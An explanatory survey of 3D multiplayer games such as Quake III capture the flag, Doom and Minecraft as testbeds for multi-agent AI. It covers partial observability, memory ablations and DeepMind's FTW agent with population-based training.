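# Large 3D multiplayer games as testbeds for multi-agent AI: what they measure and what they leave out

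## What is a 3D multiplayer game testbed, and why do researchers use one?

A 3D multiplayer game testbed is a video game that researchers have adapted so that computer programs can play it under controlled conditions, with or against other programs and sometimes people. Each program usually controls one character in a three-dimensional world shared with teammates, opponents or both, and has information about only part of that world. Researchers use these games to study how programs learn to act among other players. The early testbeds came mostly from first-person shooters of the 1990s, such as Doom, Unreal Tournament and Quake III Arena, which show the world through the character's eyes. Many recent ones run on Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and build with them.

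### A match of capture the flag

The AI company DeepMind built one of the best-known examples on Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Two teams, usually of two players each, start from bases on opposite sides of a map, which may be a maze of rooms and corridors or rough open ground. Each base holds a flag, and the team that captures the other's flag more times in five minutes wins.

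To make a capture, a player picks up the other team's flag by touching it at that team's base, carries it home and touches their own team's flag, which must be in place. Players can also tag opponents with a gadget that fires discs. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying, disappears, and returns at their own base after a delay. A dropped flag goes straight back to its base if a player from the team that owns it touches it first, but an opponent who reaches it first picks it up and carries on. When each team holds the other's flag, neither can score until someone tags the enemy carrier and recovers the flag.

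No player sees all of this. Each player's screen shows the view from their character's position, along with their team, shield and flag status, so a teammate around the corner is out of sight.

An *agent* is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. In DeepMind's experiments, an *observation* was a colour image 84 pixels square, and the agent received fifteen a second. An *action* combined turning, looking up or down, stepping sideways, stepping forward or back, tagging and jumping. The permitted settings gave 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 possible actions, and an agent chose one 4,500 times in a match. An agent's *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. The policy needs some form of memory because one image of an empty corridor doesn't show where the flag carrier went ten seconds ago.

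*Reward* is the number that tells the learning procedure how well things are going. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, all at the final whistle. Quake's own scoreboard is more generous: six points for capturing a flag, two for tagging an opponent who is carrying one, one for picking a flag up. *Reinforcement learning* means training a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent plays, and the procedure adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. What it tries to maximise at time *t* is usually a discounted sum,

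R = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Jaderberg and colleagues used γ = 0.99. At fifteen steps a second, a reward 4.6 seconds away then counts for half its value, and a win one minute away for about a ten-thousandth. An agent that receives nothing but the final result has almost nothing to learn from for most of the match, which is why researchers often reward intermediate events as well.

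### When the other players are learning too

Everything so far would apply to a single agent in a maze. Other learners add a difficulty of their own. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, describe the standard model, the Markov game. The chance that the game moves from state s to state s′ depends on the actions of all N players together: P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N). Agent 1 chooses only a₁. From its side, the chance of reaching s′ is an average over whatever the others might do:

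P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) · π₂(a₂ | s) · … · π_N(a_N | s)

The sum is over the other players' actions, and π₂ to π_N are their policies, which for simplicity depend here on the state itself. Training changes those policies, so P₁ changes too, even though the physics and the map stay the same.

In a multiplayer game, what an agent has learned can become misleading when the other players change their behavior, a problem researchers call *non-stationarity*. Suppose an agent learns to take the left-hand corridor because it is the quickest way to the enemy flag and its opponents leave it empty. If the opponents then learn to wait there, the same route gets the agent tagged. Teammates can cause this problem too, as when one who used to defend the base starts to attack and leaves it open. Li and colleagues list non-stationarity among the main obstacles in the field, along with hidden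 information, rare rewards and team coordination. *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's own summary of its project, also cites the changing behavior of other players as the reason multi-agent learning is immensely difficult.

The agent also needs opponents. Scripted bots, which follow hand-written rules, never improve, and people could not play as many matches as training takes. *Self-play* instead trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponents then improve at about the same rate as the agent, and nobody has to collect recordings of expert play first. The method produced strong backgammon programs in the 1990s and later superhuman ones for Go and chess. However, Jaderberg and colleagues warn that it can be unstable. In a team game, a copy may also fill the teammate's place, so the agent can come to rely on partners that behave just as it does. For their own agent, FTW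 ("For The Win"), Jaderberg and colleagues trained thirty different agents together instead.

### How the testbeds developed

Researchers argued for using commercial games well before agents could learn to play them from the screen. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application*, Laird and van Lent (2000) complained that AI had split into specialities and that hardly anyone was still working on systems with the whole range of human abilities. Their own group at the University of Michigan had worked on simulated pilots for military training, which required a wide range of abilities, but few other researchers could afford such work. A computer game cost $49.95, ran reliably and had expert players everywhere. It also let researchers skip most of the work on vision and motor control and concentrate on thinking, which Laird and van Lent considered an advantage, though later platforms reversed that choice.

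*Gamebots* (Adobbati, Marshall and colleagues, 2001) put the proposal into practice with software that connected outside programs to Unreal Tournament over a network. Researchers at the time usually tested teams of agents in the simulated soccer of the RoboCup competition, whose rules and task were fixed. Adobbati and colleagues feared that this would encourage techniques good only for soccer. With GameBots, researchers could test one program on several team tasks and dozens of maps, or write new tasks in the game's scripting language. About ten times a second, the server sent each program a list of the items and players in its character's view, with their positions, and the program replied with text commands such as RUNTO and a destination. Adobbati and colleagues ranked capture the flag as the hardest of the built-in games, because a team has to cover its own flag carrier while searching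 for the enemy's.

People could join the same matches through the ordinary game, and Kaminka and colleagues (2002), in a second article on GameBots, stressed the value of having people and programs play together on nearly equal footing. But the programs still had considerable advantages. They received exact coordinates and could send their characters to a named object, so they didn't need to recognise anything or steer, and their aim was perfect until the GameBots team added noise to it.

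ViZDoom let agents play the first-person shooter Doom from the screen image alone. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *ViZDoom* that no earlier shooter-based platform had allowed this, and that earlier research on shooters had given agents the positions of walls, enemies and items. The common test for learning from images was a set of Atari 2600 games, which are two-dimensional, show the player from outside and had, on average, already been mastered by the best algorithms. ViZDoom could draw nearly 7,000 small frames a second on one processor core, against 35 in normal play, so an hour of Doom took about eighteen seconds, not counting the agent's own computing time. The game could also wait for the agent's decision, and in that mode it ran deterministically, so researchers could reproduce a trial exactly.

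The first experiments on ViZDoom were modest. In one, a single agent had to shoot a stationary monster. The platform also had a real-time mode for up to eight players, and its makers ran public competitions in 2016 and 2017 in which bots fought one another using only the screen as input. In *ViZDoom Competitions*, Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) concluded that the bots were capable but could not yet compete successfully with people.

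Kempka and colleagues had considered Quake III Arena but reluctantly turned it down, partly because it lacked scripting. DeepMind chose it anyway and added a scripting layer. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting platform, which the company released to outside researchers as one of its "laboratories" for AI research (DeepMind, 2016). Its main contribution was to let researchers control what stayed the same from one trial to the next. In some levels the maze and the goal never change. In others the goal moves, so the agent has to find it once and then remember the way back. In a third group an algorithm builds a new maze every time, so knowledge of old layouts is useless. Other levels are laser-tag games against scripted bots, and some of these levels give the bots random colours so that an agent can't learn to spot them by colour alone. DeepMind ran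 its capture-the-flag matches on this platform, with learning agents in every position.

The choice of engine had drawbacks. *Unity* (2018), which presents a rival platform, acknowledges that DeepMind Lab made it possible to build navigation tasks like those in robotics and animal psychology. But it argues that the engine's 1990s technology leaves a wide gap between the simulation and the physical world, and that the engine restricts agents to a first-person view.

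Shooters also offer a narrow choice of things to do. Minecraft has no fixed objective, and *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) opened it to researchers who wanted one world for many different tasks. A demonstration of *Project Malmo* listed creativity and collaboration between players among the game's attractions. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) then supplied more than 60 million recorded pairs of a game state and the action a human player took in it, providing examples that trial and error lacks.

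Language models made it possible to build agents that could attempt a task from written instructions, without any training in the game. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced a platform on which these models control Minecraft characters and have to work together, and *PillagerBench* (2025) set teams of them against each other. A model that handles only text needs software to translate the 3D world into words and its replies into movement. The usual choice is Mineflayer, which accepts commands written in JavaScript. Because they rely on this kind of software, some of the newest testbeds are closer to GameBots than to ViZDoom.

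Two environments from 2026 add time pressure. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, found that in most earlier Minecraft benchmarks the agents had similar abilities, one agent could often do the task alone, and working slowly had no consequences. They generated 634 tasks in which agents differ in tools, speed or strength and the world changes around them. In one type of task, the team must identify an approaching disaster, such as lava, and build a shelter from suitable blocks before it arrives. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, present a four-player shooter for large multimodal models (general-purpose models trained on text and images) that keeps running while the models work out their next move.

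### The case for using games

The main argument for using these games is that they require players to combine abilities that researchers usually study separately. A player in capture the flag has to recognise a flag in an image, find a route through an unfamiliar maze, remember where the enemy base was, aim at a moving target and take account of a teammate. Beattie and colleagues regard each of these abilities as a frontier research question in itself, and combining them as a further challenge.

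Board games demand much less of this. In chess, both players see the whole board, the position changes only when someone moves, and a piece goes exactly where the player puts it. Laird and van Lent thought such games exercised little besides search and decision-making. Grid worlds, small maps of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time, remove even more, leaving little except the problem under study, such as exploration or coordination. Jaderberg and colleagues similarly criticize earlier multi-agent research because the worlds were often flat or divided into discrete states, or agents received the relevant facts directly instead of having to extract them from pixels.

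However, simpler worlds that isolate one difficulty still seem better for finding out why an agent fails. When agents fail in a grid world designed to test coordination, the likely cause is coordination. A team may lose at capture the flag because of poor aim, poor memory or two players chasing the same flag, and researchers cannot tell which from the final score. DeepMind Lab's separate levels partly solve this problem, since researchers can test navigation without opponents before combining the two.

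The second reason is that experiments with robots are expensive and run no faster than real time, as Beattie and colleagues note. Yi and colleagues add that they risk accidents and that their conditions are hard to control. Simulated games can run in parallel. DeepMind ran 1,920 copies of its capture-the-flag game at once, and each agent trained on about 450,000 matches, which would have taken more than four years of continuous play if run one after another.

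Researchers also use these games because they can recruit players who already know the controls, either to compare with an agent or to serve as its teammates. DeepMind, for example, tested its agents with forty people who had experience of first-person games. Laird and van Lent added that a commercial game is a real product which millions of people choose to play, which makes it somewhat less suspect than a simulation built for research. That is a fair point, but a game's popularity is mainly evidence that it holds people's interest, and little evidence of whether the skills involved are useful elsewhere.

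No single set-up offers all these advantages. Exact repetition is easiest when the game pauses for the agent, as it does in DeepMind Lab and in ViZDoom's waiting mode. But an agent in a paused game could spend a minute on every frame without penalty, so it still has to anticipate where a target will be but doesn't have to decide quickly. A game that runs in real time requires quick decisions but is less repeatable, because a small delay in the network or the processor can change which action arrives first.

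## How much is hidden from each player, and does hiding it test anything?

Players in capture the flag see only part of the match, so they have to work out where the opponents are, which way a stolen flag has gone and what a teammate means to do. Researchers call this limited view *partial observability* and often cite it as a reason such games are hard. But a game can hide a lot that an agent never needs to know. Researchers can test whether the hidden information matters by comparing agents that differ in what they see or remember.

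### The formal model

The standard model of a team with partial information is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It adds observations to the Markov game and gives all the agents the same reward. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning), define it by nine components. In slightly altered notation, and with one capture-the-flag team as the example, they are:

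- N, the number of agents: two teammates.
- S, the set of states. A single state records everything about the match at one instant, including the map, both flags and the position of every player.
- Aᵢ, the set of actions open to agent i: the 540 combinations of moving, turning, tagging and jumping.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), the chance of moving from state s to state s′, as in the Markov game.
- R(s, a₁, …, a_N), the reward that the whole team receives.
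- Ωᵢ, the set of observations that agent i could receive: all possible screen images.
- O(o₁, …, o_N | s′, a₁, …, a_N), the chance that the agents receive those particular observations on reaching s′.
- μ, the probabilities of the different starting states, which include the choice of map.
- γ, the discount on later rewards.

The process is *Markov* because the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. It is *decentralised* because each agent acts on its own observations. The opponents are part of P, which works only while their policies stay fixed and the state includes whatever they remember.

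No agent sees the state itself, and many different states produce the same image. What an agent saw earlier can help to tell those states apart, so its policy has to depend on its *history*,

hᵢ(t) = oᵢ(0), aᵢ(0), oᵢ(1), aᵢ(1), …, oᵢ(t)

and takes the form πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). By the end of a five-minute match this history contains about 4,500 images. Most agents therefore carry forward a summary, m, and update it at every step:

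mᵢ(t) = f(mᵢ(t−1), aᵢ(t−1), oᵢ(t))

Here f is usually a *recurrent* neural network, which feeds part of its output back into itself. Training determines what information it keeps. The FTW agent had a memory of this general type.

### A carrier at a fork

A player's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states that the match might be in. For example, if an opponent runs off with the flag and a defender loses sight of them at a fork, the defender might assign a probability of 0.6 to the left-hand route and 0.4 to the right-hand route, because the left is the opponent's shorter way home.

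A teammate is watching the left-hand corridor. If the carrier went left, the teammate would see them with probability 0.8, since a pillar or a glance the wrong way could hide them. If the carrier went right, the teammate would certainly see no one. The teammate now reports an empty corridor, and Bayes' rule gives

P(right | no one seen) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.52 ≈ 0.77

The defender should now go right instead of left, even though their screen has shown the same empty fork the whole time. A policy that used only the current image would have to treat the two moments the same way.

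A defender who hears nothing does best by always going left, which is correct 60% of the time. A defender who hears the teammate's reports goes left when the teammate sees the carrier, which happens in 48% of cases, and right otherwise, which is correct in another 40%. The reports therefore raise the defender's accuracy by 28 percentage points, to 88%. A defender who could see through walls would always be correct.

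The same calculation works for a whole map. With the actions left out for brevity, the new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s) · b(s)

where the sum is over the earlier states s. The sum moves the old belief forward to allow for what may have happened since, and O then favours the states that fit the latest observation.

In many games the teammate has no way to send a report. Suppose instead that the defender can see the teammate, who chases a carrier nine times in ten after spotting one and otherwise stays put. If the teammate stays put, the probability that the carrier went right is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.28) ≈ 0.70, where 0.28 is the chance of staying put if the carrier went left. A defender who uses the teammate's movement to infer the carrier's direction is correct 83% of the time, nearly as often as with reports. But the defender must know the teammate's policy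 to make this calculation. If the teammate has since learned to hold the corridor whatever happens, staying put is no evidence of the carrier's direction, and the probability goes back to 0.4.

The decentralised case is much harder than one agent in a maze because, in principle, each agent needs a belief about what the others have seen and how they will act on it, as well as about the map. The general problem is NEXP-complete, which implies that no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. In practice, agents learn what to remember by trial and error, and may end up approximating these beliefs or using some other strategy that wins.

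### What a game can hide

Walls and a narrow field of view hide the current state of the map. An agent can often uncover this information by turning around or looking into the next room, so hiding it is supposed to encourage exploration. The agent has to decide when looking is worth the time.

Hiding past events is supposed to make players rely on memory, but how much memory they need varies greatly. A single frame of an Atari game may not show which way a ball is moving, yet researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as complete information. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, criticize many memory tests for hiding little more than this. A player who has to remember an enemy base's location for two minutes needs a much longer memory than four frames provide.

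Other players' intentions never appear on the screen. An agent can only infer them from what the players do, as the defender did with a teammate who stood still. Researchers hope this uncertainty will lead agents to model one another.

What a teammate knows may be the most demanding kind of hidden information, and it is easy to leave out by accident. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) calls partial observability *meaningful* when one agent observes something relevant to another agent's choice of action, and the other agent neither knows it nor could infer it from its own observations. By this standard, a wall adds no meaningful partial observability if the room behind it is irrelevant or if no teammate can ever find out what is there.

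### Winning without looking

The clearest evidence that agents can ignore what a game hides comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game that shows the battlefield from above. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in computer player. Each unit sees only its surroundings, and SMAC became a popular test for teams with partial information.

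Ellis and colleagues trained two versions of each policy with two common algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. One version received its usual observations, while the other received only the current time step and the unit's identity, so all it could learn was a timetable of actions. On several maps, including one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the MAPPO timetable did as well as the version with observations. On others it did clearly worse but still won often. At least one of the algorithms learned a good timetable on ten of the fourteen maps.

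In SMAC, the same units started from the same places every time, and little happened by chance. If nothing happens by chance, some fixed list of actions does as well as the best policy. The units could also see further than they could shoot, so teammates mostly saw the same enemies.

SMACv2 randomizes the units and their starting positions and gives each type of unit its true range of sight. After these changes, the timetable policy could not learn to play well on any map, which is good evidence that agents now have to use what they observe. Ellis and colleagues built a harder version to test whether agents also need what their teammates have seen. In this version, the first agent to spot an enemy can see it from then on, but each teammate has only a probability p of ever being able to see it. With p = 1, teams of six agents facing five enemies came close to solving some maps. They struggled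 to reach even modest win rates with p = 0 and did hardly better with p = 0.5.

A gap like this shows that the missing information is valuable, but not that any agent has learned to get it from a teammate. The gap between p = 0 and p = 1 was small until Ellis and colleagues removed the list SMAC normally gives each unit of the attacks it can currently make. The gap was smaller with five agents a side, perhaps because the agents were still struggling with the basics.

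An agent may be able to memorise the solution to a deterministic 3D game if the map, starting positions and opponents never change. Memorisation is much less of a risk in capture the flag when the maps are procedurally generated and the opponents are also learning.

### Habits in place of inference

Even on random maps, agents that train together can settle on fixed habits, or *conventions*, that remove the need to infer anything about one another.

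Tessera and colleagues built a small Prediction Game to show this. Four agents each choose an action and, at the same moment, predict what the other three will choose. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are correct. Each agent normally sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. These agents scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it. *Blind* agents, which received no observations, not even the time, still scored 8.94 with a recurrent network and 9.23 without one, although the game appears to require attention to the others. The blind agents had learned to stick to particular actions, which made everyone easy to predict.

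When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a fixed programme, all the scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, and the agents that could see and remember did about as badly as the blind ones. In a further experiment, the agents trained from the start with such partners, which repeated each action for a set number of steps and began every game at a random point in their cycle. The agents with memory learned to predict these partners, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same networks could therefore use memory when the task rewarded it.

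A game in which everyone can score by doing the same thing over and over shows that agents can bypass inference, but gives little evidence of how often they do so in established tests. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues therefore examined 37 scenarios from widely used collections in a follow-up, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026). They trained recurrent and memory-free policies under matched conditions, ten times each, and counted memory as useful if it reliably raised the score and the agents' actions depended on their history.

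| Collection | What the agents do | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | Move dots to landmarks or guide each other | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | Fight battles in a fast remake of SMAC | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | The same, with random units and positions | 3 of 3 |
| MABrax | Control different parts of one robot body | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Play a card game in which players see only the others' cards | 0 of 1 |
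| Overcooked V1 | Cook together in a fully visible kitchen | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cook together with some information hidden | 0 of 11 |

The total is 16 of 37, or 43%. Every trained policy depended on history to some degree, so most of the agents were tracking things that did not improve their scores.

The results for the original SMAC maps are the most surprising, because a timetable was enough on some of them. Both findings can be true, since the remake is not the same game and a recurrent network can count steps, which would let it follow a timetable. A benefit from memory therefore doesn't prove that an agent is keeping track of hidden enemies.

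The lack of a benefit also doesn't prove that there was nothing worth remembering. Tessera and colleagues caution that their results describe what two standard algorithms learned, and in Hanabi the algorithms failed to make good use of a memory. They mention another reason for the 2025 Hanabi results in a footnote. The agents could see the entire discard pile, most of which a human player would have to remember.

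The follow-up also tried to detect whether teammates' private knowledge matters. Its measure, in simplified form, is I(hᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ), the extra information that agent i's history gives about agent j's action when agent j's own history is already known. It was above chance in one of five scenarios in Overcooked V1 and nine of eleven in V2, which fits the purpose of the redesign. However, the measure is hard to interpret, because an agent that acts only on its own history, without any shared source of randomness, would score exactly zero if the calculation included that complete history. A positive score must come from the shortened histories and statistical estimates that researchers have to use in practice.

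None of these studies used a first-person game. A view through a character's eyes hides more than a StarCraft unit's wide circle of vision, and a maze is harder to take in than a kitchen, so capture the flag probably does require memory. But the studies give reason not to assume this merely because players can't see the whole game.

### Checks a designer can run

The easiest check is to retrain the agent blind, with no observations or only a clock. In a first-person game, a designer can do this by replacing each image with a blank one. If the blind agent still scores well, a good score in that game is poor evidence of perception or of anything that depends on it.

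A second comparison removes the agents' memory and leaves them only the current image. If the score hardly changes, the agents may not need the past, or they may have failed to learn how to use it. Testing an agent with full information helps to distinguish these cases. If it does much better than the agents with and without memory, the hidden information is valuable and the agents with memory have not recovered it. Tao and colleagues call a task *memory-improvable* when agents with more information about the state do better and everything else is roughly equal. On such a task, the memory-free agent's score is a floor for judging an agent with memory, and the fully informed agent's score is a ceiling.

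However, agents may be unable to reach the ceiling. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with Battleship. In the hardest version, an agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In another, it sees a chart of all its previous hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would provide. In the third, it sees the ships. An agent that relies on memory can't be expected to match one that sees the ships, so the fair target is the performance of an agent with the chart. At the fork, the corresponding figures were 60% for the defender with no report, 88% for one who makes full use of the reports, and 100% for one who sees through walls.

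An agent that receives full information can also be a misleading baseline. In simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with some of the information hidden often beat memory-free agents that received all of it. The recurrent network evidently helped for reasons other than memory. In a maze task, changing the number of game copies run in parallel from 64 to 256 also changed the results. A designer therefore needs to keep the network and training settings as similar as possible and vary only the information.

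Each extra comparison in a large 3D game requires another training run, which takes a lot of compute. With general-purpose models that play from a prompt, a researcher can just leave out the image instead of retraining.

### Testing whether a model uses what it sees

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) has only one agent, so it cannot test inference about others, but its design is a good example of how to test the use of vision. Its tasks are set in simulated 3D kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. A typical task is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean or dirty, it may already contain coffee, and other things may be blocking the sink, so the same instruction calls for different steps and the agent has to look to know which. At each turn the agent writes a complete plan, the software carries out only the first action, and the agent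 receives new images and a note of whether the action succeeded. The software also handles walking and positioning, so an agent can't fail merely because it got lost.

Across 108 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 76.5% of the time with images and 36.1% without them, while GPT-5.2 succeeded 71.3% and 25.0% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. Claude Opus 4.5 probably completed over a third of the tasks without images because a sensible routine is often correct and the model can learn some of the rest from the success signals.

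Detailed error messages could take the place of sight. When the software explained why an action had failed, such as that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it, the text-only score of the model Qwen3-VL rose from 13.9% to 38.3%, higher than the 32.4% it scored with images and simple signals. With no feedback at all, its text-only score was 8.3%. Designers who add helpful messages may therefore remove the need for the ability they want to test.

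The evidence on memory is less clear. Agents normally received the previous image as well as the current one. Tupini and colleagues conclude that the previous image helps, and it did for some models, but the two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did slightly better without it, at 77.8% and 78.7%. Removing a model's notes to itself lowered Kimi-K2.5's score from 68.8% to 61.1% and raised GPT-4o's from 23.4% to 29.9%. In both tests the agents still had their previous plan and a list of their past actions, so neither test removed memory entirely.

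What a multiplayer game hides also depends on the interface. GameBots listed only the things within a character's view. In ROAR, Wang and colleagues give agents an image and a text description that lists the position of every coin and turret in the arena. Their published example lists fourteen coins and sixteen turrets, and the direction each turret is pointing. An agent that has to collect coins while avoiding turrets therefore doesn't need to search for either, or remember where it saw them. It still has to reach the coins, and the text doesn't list the obstacles in between. With the game paused for each decision, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.23 on the cooperative level from the text alone, 0.66 from the image alone and 0.78 from both.

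## How did agents learn capture the flag from pixels?

DeepMind first described FTW, its capture-the-flag agent, in July 2018. *Science* published the final paper in May 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). The agent started with random network weights and had no recordings of human play to imitate. By the end of training it won more often than experienced human players, though it also reacted faster. The main difficulty was finding a reward that came more often than the final result of a game but still taught the agent to win.

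### From the screen to an action

The agent worked from images 84 pixels square, and the game repeated each of its actions for four frames. Its 540 combined actions gave coarse control. For example, it could turn at only two speeds in each direction and look up or down at only one. Agents had no channel for sending messages, and each ran its own network with its own memory, so teammates could coordinate only through what they did in the match.

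The image first went through a convolutional network, which detects small patterns such as edges and combines them into larger ones. The network's output went to the agent's memory, along with the agent's previous action and the reward it had just received. Some rewards marked events that can happen out of sight, such as a teammate picking up the enemy flag, so receiving one was evidence that the event had occurred. Human players did not receive these rewards, but the flag status on the screen gave them some of the same information.

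### A fast network and a slow one

The agent's memory consisted mainly of two recurrent networks. The fast one updated at every step. The slow one updated only once every τ steps, where τ was initially between 5 and 20, or roughly a third of a second to a little over a second:

h_fast(t) = g_fast(image, last action, last reward, h_slow(t), h_fast(t−1), …)

h_slow(t) = g_slow(h_fast(t−1), h_slow(t−1)) if t is a multiple of τ, and otherwise stays the same

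Here h is a network's internal state and g is its update rule. Training a recurrent network means tracing each error back through the updates that led to it, and the error signal tends to fade along the way. Over 100 steps, the fast network makes 100 updates while a slow network with τ = 10 makes only ten, so the slow network can more easily learn to retain information from several seconds ago.

The agent computed its action from z, a short list of random numbers that summarised the situation. Each network proposed a probability distribution for z. The slow network's distribution, P, was a forecast made at its last update, and the fast network's distribution, Q, also took account of the latest images. Jaderberg and colleagues trained the agent to maximise, in simplified form,

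E_Q[R] − β · D_KL(Q ‖ P)

where R is the discounted reward, β is a weight, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from P. If z were a single number and both distributions had a standard deviation of 1, the divergence would be half the squared difference between their means. A departure of 0.2 would then cost 0.02, and a departure of 2 would cost 2. Small corrections are therefore cheap, but the fast network should abandon the forecast only when the expected gain is worth it, for example when an opponent comes round a corner. The penalty also trains the slow network to make forecasts that the fast one can follow. Jaderberg and colleagues tried more than two speeds and found that it made little difference.

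Both networks shared an external memory, a table of slots they could write to and read from later. The table can hold separate records of, say, the two base entrances, whereas a recurrent network without one has to fit everything into a single state that it keeps overwriting.

The agent also learned to predict its future reward. Training made an action more likely if the reward that followed exceeded the prediction, and less likely if it fell short. Two extra tasks gave the network something to learn from when rewards were rare. In one, it learned which actions would change the pixels in different parts of the image. In the other, it saw three consecutive observations and had to predict whether a reward came next.

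### Points for thirteen kinds of event

FTW based its more frequent rewards on the same events as Quake's scoreboard but gave each agent its own value for each event. The table lists the events, Quake's standard points, and whether FTW's initial reward was positive or negative.

| Event | Quake's points | FTW's initial reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | positive |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | positive |
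| The agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | positive |
| The agent tags any other opponent | 1 | positive |
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | positive |
| The agent returns its team's flag | 1 | positive |
| A teammate picks up the flag, or returns one (two events) | 0 | positive |
| The agent is tagged, with or without the flag (two events) | 0 | negative |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | 0 | negative |

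The rewards and penalties started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. Later changes raised or lowered a size by 20%, so they could never turn a reward into a penalty. The researchers therefore decided in advance which events were good or bad, and training determined how much each one mattered.

The policies learned from frequent rewards for thirteen kinds of event, all relevant to winning. Only the process that selected the reward values relied on a single signal per match, which was whether the team had won. DeepMind's 2019 summary is therefore misleading when it says that the agents learned to see, act, cooperate and compete "all from a single reinforcement signal per match". The abstract of the 2018 preprint more accurately gives the agent's inputs as "only pixels and game points", and a diagram in the 2019 summary also shows the points as an input.

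### Learning within a match and selection for winning

The training therefore had two objectives. For an agent with policy π, reward values w and training settings φ, they were, in slightly simplified notation,

J_inner(π | w) = E[ Σ γᵗ · w(ρ(t)) ]

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins)

where ρ(t) is the event, if any, at step t. Reinforcement learning changed π to increase J_inner while w stayed fixed. A slower process changed w and φ to increase J_outer.

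Suppose an agent gets a reward of 8 for picking up a flag and 0.5 for capturing one. It could do well on J_inner by repeatedly grabbing the flag and getting tagged. But a team of such agents would rarely win, so the outer process would tend to replace the agent with one whose rewards led to more wins.

The outer process was *population-based training*. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced it as a general method for tuning neural networks. Researchers normally choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, by running many separate trials and keeping the best. Population-based training runs the trials together. From time to time, a weak network copies the weights and settings of a stronger one, slightly alters the settings, and continues training. In an earlier experiment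 on DeepMind Lab levels, the best agent's average score was 106% of human performance with this method, compared with 93% when the same number of agents used fixed random settings. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both.

In capture the flag, the population also supplied the teammates and opponents. The procedure had five steps:

1. The system picked a map and one of the thirty agents at random, then chose three others of similar skill and divided the four into teams at random.
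2. After every 100 steps, each player's observations, actions and rewards went to the learning process for that agent. The process updated the network whenever it had collected 32 of these segments.
3. The match result updated the agents' Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength.
4. Periodically, the system compared an agent with another from the population. If it was too weak by comparison, it copied the other agent's policy, reward values and settings.
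5. After copying, each inherited value had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the system drew a new τ at random. The agent then had to play 1,000 matches before its values could change again.

In the first step, the probability of choosing a given agent was proportional to

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

where p is the first agent's estimated chance of beating it. Relative to an equal, an agent that the first would beat two times in three was 0.61 times as likely to be chosen, and one it would almost always beat about 0.01 times as likely. Close matches are more useful for learning because neither side can win whatever it does.

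For the fourth step, Jaderberg and colleagues estimated how a team of two copies of one agent would do against two copies of the other. They treated a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings, which gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)/400))

where ψ is an agent's rating. The supplement puts the threshold at 70%: if an agent's estimated chance of winning was below that, "the losing agent" copied the better one. Taken literally, the rule would make even equally matched agents copy each other. Jaderberg and colleagues may have meant that the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points per agent.

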